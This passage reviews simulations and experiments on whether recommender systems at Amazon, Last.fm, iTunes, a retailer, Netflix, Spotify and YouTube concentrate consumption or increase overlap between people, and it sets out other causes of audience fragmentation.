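The exact figures depend on the set-up. SpectralCF and BPR increased similarity only moderately in the October paper, but in the February paper, which also used Amazon data, they were among the algorithms that increased it most. For the February paper, Barlacchi and colleagues changed the selection of customers, the period and the amount of past data the algorithms learned from. They did not retest LightGCN, which had produced the largest increase in the October paper.

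### Amazon shoppers and Last.fm listeners

The Last.fm results are more relevant to culture and show much weaker effects. Similarity rose by at most about 15% between no adoption and full adoption, and fell slightly under ItemKNN, which recommends items that the same people tend to consume. Because listeners had few artists in common to begin with, even the largest rise was small in absolute terms. If two listeners had a Jaccard index of 0.020, a 15% increase would take it to 0.023.

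Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The 15% figure comes from comparing adoption rates for a single algorithm at the end of the two years. When the researchers averaged over all the algorithms and tracked similarity month by month, listeners who followed more recommendations were slightly less alike. The safest reading is that recommendations had little effect on overlap between these listeners.

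The definition of an item, along with Last.fm's larger catalogue, probably helps to explain the contrast with Amazon. Amazon customers who buy different brands of coffee count as having bought the same thing, whereas Last.fm users who listen to different jazz pianists count as having nothing in common. The Amazon results may therefore be closer to evidence about genres than about individual works. If the researchers had grouped Last.fm's artists into a few dozen genres, listeners would have looked far more alike, and the measured effect of recommendations might have been different.

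The Last.fm data covers only 366 people who were active between 2006 and 2008, before streaming became the usual way to listen to music. In both simulations, users never talk to each other, get tired of an artist or read a review.

### What the later paper revises

The October paper concluded that the feedback loop makes individuals' purchases more varied, but the February paper withdraws this conclusion. It was based on a comparison at the end of the simulation, when users with higher adoption rates had more varied purchases than users with lower ones. The February paper also follows users over time, and finds that individuals' purchases became steadily less varied at every adoption rate, under every algorithm and in both datasets.

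Both findings can be true. Suppose diversity on some scale starts at 70 for people who follow recommendations and 50 for people who don't, and both groups lose 20 points over two years. The followers still finish ahead, 50 to 30, but it would be wrong to say that two years of the recommendation loop had broadened their tastes. The February paper calls the apparent gains "illusory" for this reason.

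However, it overstates the loop's role in the decline. Individual diversity fell at a similar pace at every adoption rate in the study, including zero, so something else is probably responsible for much of the narrowing. One possible cause is the use of the Gini to measure diversity. Someone who has bought five things once each has an individual Gini of 0, so any later repeat purchases can only leave it unchanged or raise it. Another possible cause is the assumption that 40% of the items people consider on their own are past favourites.

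The finding on overlap is more secure for Amazon, because the adoption rate clearly mattered there. Customers became more alike over time at every rate, but more so when they followed more recommendations.

### Music listeners before and after a recommender

Simulations can't show how real people respond to recommendations, so *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?* (2014), by Hosanagar, Fleder and two colleagues, examines music listeners' habits before and after they got a recommender. The recommender was a free add-on that a company offered in 2007 for iTunes, Apple's music player. When someone played a song, the add-on displayed six similar artists, with songs to sample and buy. The company's website also let people look through the play histories of users with similar libraries. When people signed up, the add-on sent the company a list of every song already in their library and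 when they had added each one.

The researchers compared 858 people who got the recommender add-on in March 2007 with 858 similar people who got it in May or later. They looked at the songs each group added in January and February, when neither group had the add-on, and in March and April, when only the first group had it. They estimated the recommender's effect by subtracting the second group's change from the first group's.

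Overlap rose sharply. The share of pairs with at least one new artist in common went from 24% to 46% in the group with recommendations, and barely changed in the other group. The researchers split this increase into two parts:

- The **volume effect** comes from people acquiring more music. Two people who each add 200 songs are more likely to have an artist in common than two people who each add 100.
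- The **product-mix effect** comes from people choosing more similar music, with the amount held constant.

The first group added 97,226 songs in the first two months and 173,088 in the next two, so a large volume effect was likely. To remove it, the researchers drew random samples from the later songs that were only as large as the earlier total, and measured overlap again:

| Pairs with an artist in common | January–February | March–April |
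|---|---|---|
| **All songs** | | |
| With recommendations | 24% | 46% |
| Without | 20% | 20% |
| **Equal number of songs** | | |
| With recommendations | 24% | 35% |
| Without | 19% | 20% |

The total effect is 23 percentage points, of which 10 remain when the number of songs is equal. The product-mix effect therefore accounts for about 44% of the increase and the volume effect for 56%. On the study's other measures of similarity, the product-mix effect accounts for 44% to 55%.

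The average over all pairs of listeners could have hidden a split into separate groups, as in the example of the two camps. To check, the researchers sorted listeners into five clusters by taste. Listeners became more alike both within and across clusters. With the number of songs held equal, similarity clearly increased only between listeners in different clusters, the opposite of what people who fear fragmentation would expect.

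More surprisingly, concentration fell while overlap rose. The Gini coefficient for the group with recommendations fell from 0.906 to 0.877. This can happen even when people add the same amount of music. For example, suppose one listener adds ten songs by artist A, another adds ten by artist B, and nobody adds any by C. In a later period, each adds five by their usual artist and five by C. The totals change from 10, 10 and 0 to 5, 5 and 10, so the Gini falls from 0.33 to 0.17, and the listeners now have an artist in common. So overlap can rise when people explore the same less popular music, even if they don't all move towards the hits.

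The study is weak evidence for the popularity loop because the add-on chose similar artists mostly from information about the music itself, with only about 10% of the weight on what other people played. It increased overlap more simply, by showing the same six suggestions to people who played the same artist. Among pairs of listeners who already had an artist in common in the first period, 67% of those with recommendations also had one in the second, compared with 38% of those without.

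The researchers did not assign the add-on at random, and people may have installed it because they were about to start exploring more music anyway. This is less likely because the two groups did not diverge between January and February, before either had the add-on, and because people in the comparison group also became more alike after they joined in May. But about half of the first group uninstalled the add-on before the study ended, and the main results leave these people out. When the researchers replaced them with people from the comparison group, the total increase in overlap was smaller but still clear. The product-mix effect remained statistically significant on one measure but not on another.

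The period after joining was also short, two months at most, and adding a song to a library is not the same as listening to it. The study makes it hard to argue that personalisation always fragments an audience. It doesn't show that today's streaming services have the same effect, since they rely much more on other users' behaviour and offer nearly unlimited music for a fixed price.

### A randomised experiment at a retailer

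Hosanagar's next study used random assignment and the kind of recommender that should produce the popularity loop. In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, a 2017 manuscript that appeared in a journal in 2019, Lee and Hosanagar analysed an experiment on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. It ran for two weeks in August 2013 and included 1,138,238 visitors. About a tenth saw a panel of products also viewed by people who had viewed the current item. Another tenth saw products also bought by people who had bought it, and the rest saw no recommendations.

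Both kinds of recommendation made sales more concentrated. With recommendations based on purchases, the top product category's share of sales rose from 2.2% to 5.6%, and the share of the top five rose from 10.0% to 14.5%. The effect was stronger when Lee and Hosanagar compared individual products instead of categories. The diversity of each person's purchases barely changed, but most buyers bought only one thing during the experiment, so it had little room to change.

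The results for films are the most relevant to culture. People who saw recommendations based on purchases individually bought films from more genres, but the group's total sales were more concentrated in the top genres. The largest genre in this group, comedy, had a share of sales 11 percentage points higher than the largest genre, action, had among people without recommendations. Lee and Hosanagar think similar customers explored in the same direction because the recommender used the same data for all of them. But only 993 people in the whole experiment bought a film, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

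Recommendations increased sales of both popular and niche products, but popular products gained more, so niche products lost market share even though they sold more copies than before. This may be good news for a small film distributor, but the change in share may matter more to someone who cares about which films a population has in common.

The experiment is much better evidence of cause and effect than the iTunes study, but it covered only the beginning of the loop. The retailer updated its recommendations every three days, so the loop repeated only a few times. Nearly 80% of visitors saw no recommendations, and the recommender probably learned mostly from their choices. If everyone had seen recommendations for years, concentration might have risen much further, or it might have levelled off as in the 60-and-40 example.

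Lee and Hosanagar also did not directly measure overlap between customers. Higher concentration usually means more overlap, but in the iTunes study the two moved in opposite directions. These studies suggest that the type of recommender matters. The one that relied mainly on the music's own characteristics spread purchases out, while those that relied on other customers' behaviour concentrated them. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in their products, customers and methods.

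Neither type represents current practice well. The retailer used a standard form of collaborative filtering that finds products that tend to attract the same customers, while services such as Netflix now use deep learning and many more signals. People also buy household goods, such as toasters and nappies, for reasons that have little to do with what their friends will want to talk about.

### When more overlap adds little

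More overlap could mean that people share many works or only a few. Fleder and Hosanagar point out that customers' purchases would be perfectly correlated if everyone bought the same single product, and also if everyone bought every product equally. The Jaccard index would be 1 in both cases, even though people who have all seen the same 50 films have far more to talk about than people who have all seen only the same one. In the iTunes study, people acquired music by a wider range of artists as they became more alike, which is closer to sharing many works. LightGCN's 20 categories are closer to sharing only a few.

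The volume effect is limited on a streaming service. People can add any number of songs to a library, but they have only so many hours to listen. Once subscribers have no more time to listen, recommendations can increase overlap only by changing the mix of what they hear, so the 10 points from the iTunes study are a better guide than the 23. When people do consume more, the extra overlap may mean little to them. Two colleagues who have each half-listened to 500 artists will have many in common, but perhaps neither will want to discuss any of them.

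The loop also favours works that already have an audience. This may do little harm if people mainly want something to talk about, because chance matters most among works of similar appeal, and one good comedy serves that purpose as well as another. It is a greater problem for the democratic argument, which holds that a common culture should include works from and about minorities. A new film in a minority language has little viewing data, so a recommender that relies on past viewing will rarely show it to anyone outside the group that already watches such films. Overlap could therefore rise for years while the works people share come from fewer cultures.

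Finally, greater overlap may mean that people end up with works they like less. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, recommendations with a strong influence increased sales but led customers to buy products further from their tastes. They note that being able to discuss a film with others might make up for the worse match, as it does for Ana and Ben. But a feedback loop based on sales data pushes people towards the same products just as readily when those products are ones they may have less reason to discuss, such as coffee.

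## How better targeting can spread people across more works

A recommender that learns more from the same data defaults to popular titles less often, so people's viewing or listening can spread over more titles. Large experiments at Netflix and Spotify have found this effect, which appears to conflict with the studies where recommendations concentrated purchases or made people's choices more alike.

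### From a safe guess to a better match

Aridor and colleagues describe the mechanism with a model of three titles: a superstar, a middle-tail title and a long-tail title, which stand for the most popular, moderately popular and least popular titles in a catalogue. How much a viewer likes a title depends on its general popularity plus the viewer's own taste, which can be positive or negative. The superstar is the favourite of the largest group of viewers, but some prefer one of the other titles. The service recommends one title, which makes the viewer more likely to choose it. The viewer then watches one of the three, or nothing.

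In a more detailed version, the service knows how popular each title is, but gets only a noisy signal of each viewer's taste. Because it can't fully trust the signal, it gives it a weight between 0 and 1. The score of title *j* for viewer *i* is

$$s_{ij} = \mu_j + w_j\,\eta_{ij} \qquad w_j = \frac{\delta\lambda_j\sigma^2}{1+\delta\lambda_j\sigma^2}$$

where *μ* is popularity, *η* is the signal and *w* is its weight. The weight rises with the quality of the technology (*δ*), the amount of data about the title (*λ*) and how much tastes vary between viewers (*σ*²).

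Suppose one viewer would love a middle-tail drama and another would love a long-tail documentary. Both feel neutral about the superstar, which scores 10 on popularity alone. Engineers then improve the technology, making *δ* 3.5 times as large:

| | Popularity | Signal | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superstar, either viewer | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Drama, first viewer | 8 | +4 | 8 + 0.30 × 4 = 9.2 | 8 + 0.60 × 4 = 10.4 |
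| Documentary, second viewer | 4 | +8 | 4 + 0.10 × 8 = 4.8 | 4 + 0.28 × 8 = 6.2 |

If the signals are accurate, each viewer's favourite is worth 12 to them. Before the improvement, both viewers get the superstar. Afterwards, the first gets the drama, but the second still gets the superstar because the documentary is less popular and the service has less data about it. The service would recommend the documentary only with a weight above 0.75, which would require a *δ* more than 27 times the original.

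The effect on a whole population depends on how many viewers prefer each title (*p*) and how often the recommender identifies them (*q*). Whenever it fails, it recommends the superstar. The shares of recommendations are therefore

$$f_M = p_M q_M \qquad f_L = p_L q_L \qquad f_S = 1 - p_M q_M - p_L q_L$$

Suppose 30% of viewers prefer the middle-tail title and 10% the long-tail one. An update raises the recommender's success rate from 50% to 70% for the first group and from 10% to 15% for the second. The middle-tail title's share of recommendations rises from 15% to 21%, the long-tail title's from 1% to 1.5%, and the superstar's falls from 84% to 77.5%. The HHI falls from 0.73 to 0.64.

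Total viewing rises in the model because some people who would have ignored the superstar watch the title recommended in its place. But average enjoyment per title watched may not rise, because while some people switch from the superstar to their favourite and are better off, others who would have watched nothing now watch something they like only a little.

The model makes the mechanism clear, but it is weak evidence that the mechanism operates. It assumes that better technology helps middle-tail titles most, and the detailed version only explains why that is plausible. Aridor and colleagues also present the model as a way to tie their findings together, so its agreement with those findings is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. A title's value in the model doesn't depend on whether anyone else watches it, so every move from a hit to a personal favourite counts as an improvement,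 even for people like Ana and Ben who would have enjoyed talking about the same film.

### Two months of updates at Netflix

The experiment covered 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start. The other, like most Netflix members, received every update released during the period. Engineers changed the design and training of the models, the weight given to actions such as plays and thumbs ratings, the rankers for particular parts of the interface, and the data fed into the system. The experiment measures the combined effect of these routine changes and can't show which of them mattered.

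Aridor and colleagues defined superstars as the top 5% of titles by plays, the long tail as the bottom half, and the middle tail as the 45% in between. In a catalogue of 7,000 titles, about the size of Netflix's in the United States, that would make 350 superstars, 3,150 middle-tail titles and 3,500 long-tail titles.

| | Change due to the updates |
|---|---|
| HHI of recommendations | –5.7% |
| HHI of plays | –1.2% |
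| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played per person | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Share of first plays in a session that came from recommendations | +0.5% |

Recommendations shifted from superstars to moderately popular works, and plays then shifted the same way. The biggest titles lost the most, while the least popular works barely changed. Some economists had instead expected digital technology to help both the hits and the most obscure works at the expense of those in between.

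Plays spread out much less than recommendations did, probably because people can still search for a hit or hear about it from friends when it disappears from the top of their homepage. The frozen group also lived among people with the updated version, which may have hidden part of the effect.

The changes are small, but they reflect only two months of work. The 0.21% gain in days with a play is about a twentieth of the 4% that Netflix would lose by going back to matrix factorisation, according to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. The weekly effects on engagement were stable or growing during the test.

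The same study supports the idea that matching matters more than exposure. People are more likely to watch a title Netflix recommends to them than an average person is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of this gap exists because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more likely to watch them, and another 42% because these people respond more strongly to the recommendation than an average person would. The effect of recommending a title to an average person accounts for only 7%. Titles of middling popularity benefit most from this targeting. The study does not independently confirm the experiment's findings, because it also uses Netflix data and shares five of its six authors with the experiment.

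### Whether viewers liked the titles more

The updates helped people find more titles they liked. Subscribers completed 1.3% more titles and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. Aridor and colleagues counted a title as completed if someone watched it for a minimum time on the first day, or to the end if it was shorter than that. The result was the same with a minimum of 15, 30 or 45 minutes.

But people also started more titles, and they watched a smaller share of them for at least 30 minutes and rated a smaller share positively. The 15-minute and 45-minute shares did not change, and neither did the ratio of positive to negative ratings.

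Aridor and colleagues think the extra titles may explain the declines. People tended to like the first titles they tried more than later ones, so trying more titles lowers the average. To allow for this, the researchers compared the first title that people in each group played, then the second, and so on, and calculated the range of effects that the extra viewing could be hiding. These ranges did not consistently show better or worse matches. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people found more to watch, but not that they enjoyed the average title more.

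All six authors worked at Netflix during the project, and Netflix benefits from the conclusion that its recommender helps a wide range of titles. They published the unfavourable results on match quality, which is mildly reassuring, but outside researchers can't easily repeat the analysis. A similar experiment with independent access to the data would be valuable.

### Podcasts on Spotify

An earlier experiment at Spotify replaced popular recommendations with personal ones more abruptly. Holtz and colleagues analysed data from 18 April to 2 May 2019 on 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on Spotify. All of them saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the ten podcasts using each person's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts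 among people of their gender, age group and country.

Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.90% because more people tried podcasts. The share who streamed at least one rose from 4.8% to 6.5%. People who would have tried podcasts whether or not their list was personalised streamed slightly fewer when it was.

Holtz and colleagues measured individual diversity by the entropy of each person's streams across thirteen categories, such as comedy and true crime. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, diversity was 11.51% lower in the personalised group. This is not a causal estimate, because the personalised list also attracted people who would otherwise have streamed nothing, and they may have had narrower interests. A separate estimate for people who would have streamed a podcast with either list also shows a fall. Nobody can observe directly who those people are, so the estimate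 relies on predicting who they are from age, gender and how long they had been on Spotify.

The measure is a bigger problem. The average listener in each group streamed fewer than two podcasts, so the entropy depended heavily on how many category tags each podcast had. One stream of a podcast with four tags scores 1.39 (ln 4), while one stream each of two single-tag podcasts from different categories scores only 0.69 (ln 2). Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall came from tags. The result is therefore weak evidence that personalisation narrowed anyone's taste.

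Holtz and colleagues found that aggregate diversity rose by 5.96%. They measured it by comparing each listener's mix of categories with the average mix in that listener's group, so it rises when listeners become less like the average listener. It is therefore closer to a measure of fragmentation than of how evenly streams are spread over categories. Aggregate diversity rose by 14.04% for streams that began on the home screen and showed no clear change for streams that began elsewhere in the app.

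The main results use the thirteen categories, but an appendix includes a result for individual podcasts. Among the 1,000 most streamed, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.692 to 0.642, so listening spread more evenly across podcasts as well as across categories.

The effects shrank quickly after the test ended. This is weak evidence about lasting habits, because Spotify removed the row for a while and then gave the personalised version to everyone. The experiment also covers only people's first podcasts. Someone who has listened for years has given the service far more data and knows about far more podcasts without its help.

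### Music on Spotify and YouTube

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied the music that more than 100 million people played in July 2019. They mapped songs so that those often found in the same playlists were close together, then measured how widely each person's songs were spread across the map. For nearly everyone, the songs Spotify chose were less varied than the songs they found themselves. People whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 also came to rely less on Spotify's choices.

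Neither finding shows that recommendations narrow taste. People may use recommendations when they want more of the same and search when they want something different. The category of songs that Spotify chose also includes charts and playlists by human editors, so it doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms. Anderson and colleagues call the relationship an association. The survey by Pappalardo and colleagues wrongly lists their study as finding that personalised recommendations increase diversity.

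Anderson and colleagues also ran a one-week experiment with 540,000 users of Spotify's free version. Ranking the songs in seven playlists by relevance to the listener, instead of by popularity, increased streams by 26% among people with narrow tastes and by 10% among people with broad tastes. This is a further sign that people listen more to songs matched to their tastes than to hits. But the study measured variety only within each person's listening, so it doesn't show whether listeners became more or less like each other.

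*Breaking the Loop* reports newer experiments with several changes to the recommender on the YouTube Music homepage. The tests lasted two weeks or less, with millions of daily visitors for each version. The most relevant change corrected for people clicking on songs partly because they are at the top of the page. During training, an extra part of the model estimated how much of each click was due to position. Engineers left this part out when they ranked songs for users.

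This change spread recommendations more than any other single change tested. The most-shown 1% of items lost share, while the least-shown 20% appeared 9.2% more often. Listening to music that was new to the user rose by 4.7%, with no significant change in overall use of the homepage. Unlike at Netflix, the least popular items gained, but the service had rarely shown them before, so a 9.2% increase in appearances may have produced few extra plays.

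The same change reduced listening to songs and albums released in the past week by 3.4%. New releases by famous artists had benefited from the bias that engineers removed. This may matter for shared experience, because many people can discover and discuss a new album in the same week. A recommender that helps people explore old and obscure music could give them fewer chances to do that.

Engineers also tried simply giving new releases a higher score. Users saw many more of them for a few days but often didn't click, and the rest of the system soon ranked them lower again. This fits the Netflix model, in which lesser-known works gain because the recommender has identified people who want them. Works that a service promotes without finding the right audience may lose their advantage as soon as the system learns from users' responses.

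### What the recommender replaces

Experiments that seem to disagree have often compared different things:

| Experiment | New system | Compared with | Consumption became |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, 2025 | updated personal recommendations | slightly older personal recommendations | less concentrated |
| Spotify podcasts, 2019 | personal recommendations | hits among similar people | less concentrated |
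| North American retailer, 2013 | products that other customers viewed or bought | no recommendations | more concentrated |

Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation showed that the same recommender can increase concentration compared with unaided choice and reduce it compared with a bestseller list. The real experiments fit this pattern. Concentration rose when the retailer added recommendations where there had been none, and fell when Spotify used them to replace a list of hits.

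*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* shows how much the comparison matters within one service. It uses a model of two million American subscribers to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its current recommender with something else:

| Replacement | Engagement | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most popular titles for everyone | –12% | +42.5% | –0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | –4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |
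| Random titles | –16% | –2.5% | –0.7% |

The current personalised system spreads viewing much more widely than a list of hits would, but concentrates it slightly more than random recommendations would. Random recommendations probably lower the HHI only slightly because people ignore many of them and find the hits for themselves.

The Gini coefficient hardly changes in any of these cases because it compares every pair of titles, and most titles have small audiences under all four systems. The HHI depends mostly on the biggest titles, where the systems differ. A researcher who reported only the Gini could conclude that switching to a list of hits would leave viewing almost as spread out as before.

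These figures come from a model, but its predictions agreed fairly well with a five-week experiment in which Netflix made some kinds of titles more prominent. The matrix factorisation was a basic, untuned version, so the comparison may exaggerate how far the technology has come. Five of the six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth had been a paid contractor.

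### Works, genres and the stage of the technology

Counting categories instead of works can also reverse a result. Suppose two people play the same crime podcast and two others play the same comedy podcast. Later, each of the four plays a different crime podcast. Their listening is now less concentrated by podcast, with the HHI falling from 0.5 to 0.25, but more concentrated by category, with the HHI rising from 0.5 to 1.

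Listening on Spotify became less concentrated at both levels, while sales at the retailer became more concentrated at both. Aridor and colleagues report concentration only for individual titles, so Netflix subscribers could have moved from different hits to lesser-known series of the same kind without this appearing in the paper's results.

The effect of an improvement also depends on how good the recommender already is. In the detailed version of the Netflix model, a very poor recommender gives everyone the superstar. The first improvements mainly match the superstar to the people who like it best. Later ones help middle-tail titles, and the long tail gains most only when the recommender is extremely good. A service that introduces a simple recommender could therefore concentrate viewing at first, even if years of later improvements spread it out again. The retailer's system was probably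 at an earlier stage than Netflix's was in 2025.

A newer algorithm does not necessarily spread people across more works. In the simulations of Amazon shoppers, LightGCN made people's purchases much more alike, while the older NeuMF made them less alike. The amount of data also matters. A small streaming service could use the same algorithms as Netflix and still have too little data about its middle-tail films to recommend them with confidence.

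These differences may not explain everything. Pappalardo and colleagues describe two experiments that one research team ran at an online music store. In the first, most kinds of recommender, including collaborative filtering, made sales more diverse than they were without recommendations. In the second, one version of collaborative filtering made sales less diverse and another had no effect. If results vary this much at one store, it is risky to apply a finding from Netflix to every service that recommends films.

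### Lower concentration can come with more overlap

Aridor and colleagues measure concentration using the HHI of titles and the shares of the three popularity groups, but they do not measure overlap between subscribers. The fall in the HHI of plays after the updates therefore does not show that people had less in common.

Two people have about *k*² × HHI titles in common, where *k* is the number of different titles each of them watches, so overlap can rise while the HHI falls if people watch more titles. Suppose people watch 10 titles each and the HHI is 0.020, so that two people share about 2.0 titles. If they then watch 12 titles each and the HHI falls by a fifth, to 0.016, they share about 2.3. This is the volume effect from the iTunes study, and it can occur even as consumption becomes less concentrated.

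The Netflix updates reduced the HHI of plays by 1.2% and raised the number of different titles per person by 1.2%. Combining the two gives three different answers about overlap:

| | Formula | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two random plays are of the same title | HHI | –1.2% |
| Share of one person's titles that another has also watched | *k* × HHI | about 0% |
| Number of titles two people have in common | *k*² × HHI | +1.2% |

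The HHI would have had to fall by about 2.4% to reduce the average number of titles in common. These estimates are rough because the formula requires an HHI that counts each viewer once per title, while the published figure is for plays and may count every episode of a series. If the updates changed how many episodes of the biggest shows people watched, the true change in overlap could differ. Overlap in what people watched probably changed very little, and the direction is unknown.

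Overlap in what Netflix showed different subscribers probably fell. The concentration of recommendations, measured by the HHI, fell 5.7%, and the homepage presumably stayed about the same size, so subscribers were not shown more titles, which could have offset that fall. Overlap in what they watched stayed about the same.

The same calculation changes the ranking of the alternatives to Netflix's current system. If the number of different titles people watch is proportional to engagement, two subscribers would have about 10% more titles in common under a list of hits than under the current system, and 27% more under matrix factorisation. The increase is smaller for the list of hits, even though it concentrates viewing more, because people would watch less. With random recommendations, subscribers would have about 31% fewer titles in common, mostly because they would watch much less.

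In the Spotify test, people who tried podcasts probably had fewer in common under personalisation, because they each streamed slightly fewer and their listening was less concentrated. But personalisation also led more people to try podcasts. For overlap to stay the same across everyone in the test, including those who streamed none, the HHI, a measure of concentration, would have had to fall by roughly 40% to offset the extra streams. Holtz and colleagues don't report the HHI, so it's unclear whether two random subscribers became more or less likely to have a podcast in common.

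Music streaming is another case in which overlap can change without a matching change in concentration. *Does Music Streaming Favor the Mainstream?*, a research summary from the Marketing Science Institute, reports that algorithms appear to make listeners more alike while leaving aggregate diversity largely unchanged. It also reports that streaming expands people's listening overall, which would increase overlap even if concentration stayed the same.

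Playing more titles can't offset falling concentration forever. Netflix subscribers played 1.2% more titles but watched for only 0.37% longer, so the average time per title fell by about 0.8%. If later updates continue to spread viewing out, the number of titles each person plays will eventually stop rising, and overlap will then fall along with the HHI.

An unchanged average can also hide the loss of works that everyone knows. Suppose three friends each watch only title X one year, so each pair has one title in common. The next year, the first watches A and B, the second B and C, and the third C and A. Each pair still has one title in common, but there is no title that all three can discuss. A shift from the biggest hits to thousands of middle-tail titles could have the same effect across a whole country, and neither the HHI nor the average overlap between pairs would be enough to detect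 it.

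## Causes of audience fragmentation other than personalisation

Two months of updates to Netflix's recommender reduced the concentration of plays by 1.2%. Over several decades, the biggest television programmes have lost a much larger part of their audience, and some of that loss came before most homes had a streaming service. Other things changed over the same years, and each should leave different traces in the data:

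| Possible cause | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| More channels and larger catalogues | Top titles lose share when choice grows, even where everyone sees the same menu |
| On-demand viewing | Fewer people watch at the same time, but total audiences over several months hold up |
| Cheaper production | More new works appear, and they attract a real share of plays |
| Social media and online video | People spend less time on television, especially young people |
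| AI-generated works | These works take a growing share of plays |
| Personalisation | People with the same catalogue grow apart when the recommender changes |

### Television audiences before and after streaming

The top American entertainment shows had lower ratings in 2019 than in the 1950s. A rating is the percentage of homes with a television that watched a programme. TIME's *Radio Top Ten*, which despite its title lists television shows from the 1950s, puts *The Ed Sullivan Show* first with a rating of 40.3 and the tenth show at 27.2. The last episode of *M\*A\*S\*H* in 1983 reached 60.2, the highest Nielsen rating on record according to the reference publisher EBSCO. In 2019 the top entertainment programme, *The Big Bang Theory*, had a rating of 10.6, according to TV Guide's *Most Popular TV Shows of All Time, Ranked*. The comparison is rough because the 1950s figures come from a different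 ratings company, but even the tenth show on that list had more than twice the rating of *The Big Bang Theory*.

In Britain, the number of programmes with more than 10 million viewers fell from 191 in 2007 to 64 in 2017, according to research by the communications regulator Ofcom, reported by Brentwood Live. Personalised streaming probably contributed to the fall, but only about a third of British homes had a subscription streaming service in early 2017, according to Ofcom's *Media Nations UK 2026* (2026).

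Soap operas account for most of the decline in large television audiences. The number of programmes with more than 8 million viewers fell from 634 to 201 over the same ten years, while the number of soap episodes with audiences that large fell from 508 to 63. British viewers lost the habit of watching the same few series several times a week. The number of other programmes with more than 8 million viewers rose slightly, from 126 to 138.

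The decline continued after 2017. Programmes with more than 4 million viewers fell from 2,490 in 2014 to 1,184 in 2022, and Ofcom again pointed to soaps, along with the main evening news bulletins. According to informitv's *United Kingdom viewers watching less* (2023), only 10 programmes passed 10 million viewers in 2022, and only 48 on subscription streaming services passed 4 million. So streaming had not made up for the lost mass audiences.

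On-demand viewing seems to spread audiences over time more than it breaks them up. *Adolescence*, a British drama on Netflix, had 12.2 million viewers by the end of March 2025, according to Ofcom's *Tuning into YouTube*, and 16.0 million by the end of the year. Almost a quarter of those viewers therefore first watched it after March. They share the series with earlier viewers, but they missed the weeks when most people were discussing it.

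On-demand viewers can also choose to watch a programme at about the same time. Live viewing made up 23% of all viewing for the first episode of the BBC's *The Celebrity Traitors* in October 2025, and 35% for the finale. The share of the remaining viewing that took place on the day of broadcast rose from 24% to 61%. Ofcom attributes these increases to cliffhangers and discussion on social media.

Online video has taken time from television, mostly among the young. In 2025, people in Britain aged 16 to 34 spent 23% of their viewing time at home on YouTube and 6% on the BBC. For people aged 55 and over, the figures were 7% and 26%. YouTube both personalises its recommendations and has far more videos than any broadcaster has programmes. Viewing times alone can't show which of these matters more.

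### The biggest songs

The ten most popular songs in the United States had 0.52% of all audio streams in the first half of 2025, down from as much as 1.6% a few years earlier, according to Music Business Worldwide's *If your music strategy is 'quick hits' on the US charts* (2025). The share probably fell again in 2026. Lakes Media Network's *Halfway through 2026, female artists are tops, says new report* (2026) gives nearly 571 million streams for the top song, Ella Langley's "Choosin' Texas", and just over 340 million for the second. The other eight each had no more than the second, so the ten together had at most about 3.6 billion. Luminate's *Midyear Report* (2026) puts total US audio streams at 732.7 billion, so the top ten's share was at most 0.5%.

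Half-year shares are higher than full-year ones because songs peak at different times. In 2025, the top ten songs had about 5.9 billion of 1.4 trillion streams, or 0.42%, according to figures in Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026). In 2022 the top ten had 4.7 billion, according to InsideHook's *The Top 10 Streaming Songs in the US Are Becoming Less Popular*. Total streams and the top ten's streams both grew by roughly a quarter between those years, so the top ten's full-year share hardly changed. The long decline in that share may have slowed, even though recommenders kept improving.

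A change in who used streaming may partly explain the earlier decline. If the first streaming users were young fans of current hits, the top ten would lose share as older listeners joined, even if nobody's taste changed.

Older music is another likely cause. A record shop has limited shelf space, but a streaming service can keep every old hit available. Music Business Worldwide's commentary *Scared Hitless?* calls new hits "a smaller engine within a larger machine". By the outlet's calculation, songs less than 18 months old had only 24.2% of US audio streams in the first half of 2025. Over the full year, plays of such songs fell by 1.6% while total plays rose by 4.6%.

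Old songs can still be widely shared. Fleetwood Mac's "Dreams", from 1977, was the 28th most-played song in the United States in 2025, five years after it featured in a viral video trend. Social media can therefore draw listeners to the same song as well as spread them across many.

Listening can be uneven even when the top ten have a small share of it. InsideHook also reports that the top 1% of artists had 90% of on-demand audio plays in 2020. Both figures can be right because streaming services carry so many artists that 1% of them is a very large number.

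### Charts in different countries

Whether countries are becoming more alike is a separate question from whether people within a country are. *Exploring patterns in European singles charts* (2015) compared charts in 12 countries. Between 2004 and 2015, hits reached their peak much faster than in earlier decades, and the delay between two countries no longer depended on how different their cultures were. The paper attributes this to the internet. By contrast, *Cultural divergence in popular music* (2021), cited in *Social Links vs. Language Barriers* (2024), reports that music listening on Spotify was becoming more diverse across countries.

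In 2025, local artists had 79.2% of streams in India, 75.2% in Brazil and 74.5% in Japan, according to Luminate. In the United Arab Emirates, 91.6% of streams went to artists from outside the region. Because these differences are so large, any measure of global overlap depends heavily on which countries stream the most. The American share of the world's audio streams fell from 43.4% in 2019 to 27.9% in the first half of 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide. As more people in other countries start streaming, American hits lose global share even if existing users play them just as often.

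According to *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (2024), the American share of radio charts had risen rapidly since the 1960s, but the rise slowed from the 1990s as CDs made production more accessible, MTV adapted its programming to different countries, and countries such as France set quotas for local music on the radio. Recommenders could help or hurt local music. The paper finds that their effect depends on the algorithm, and that ItemKNN, for example, tends to promote local music in most countries.

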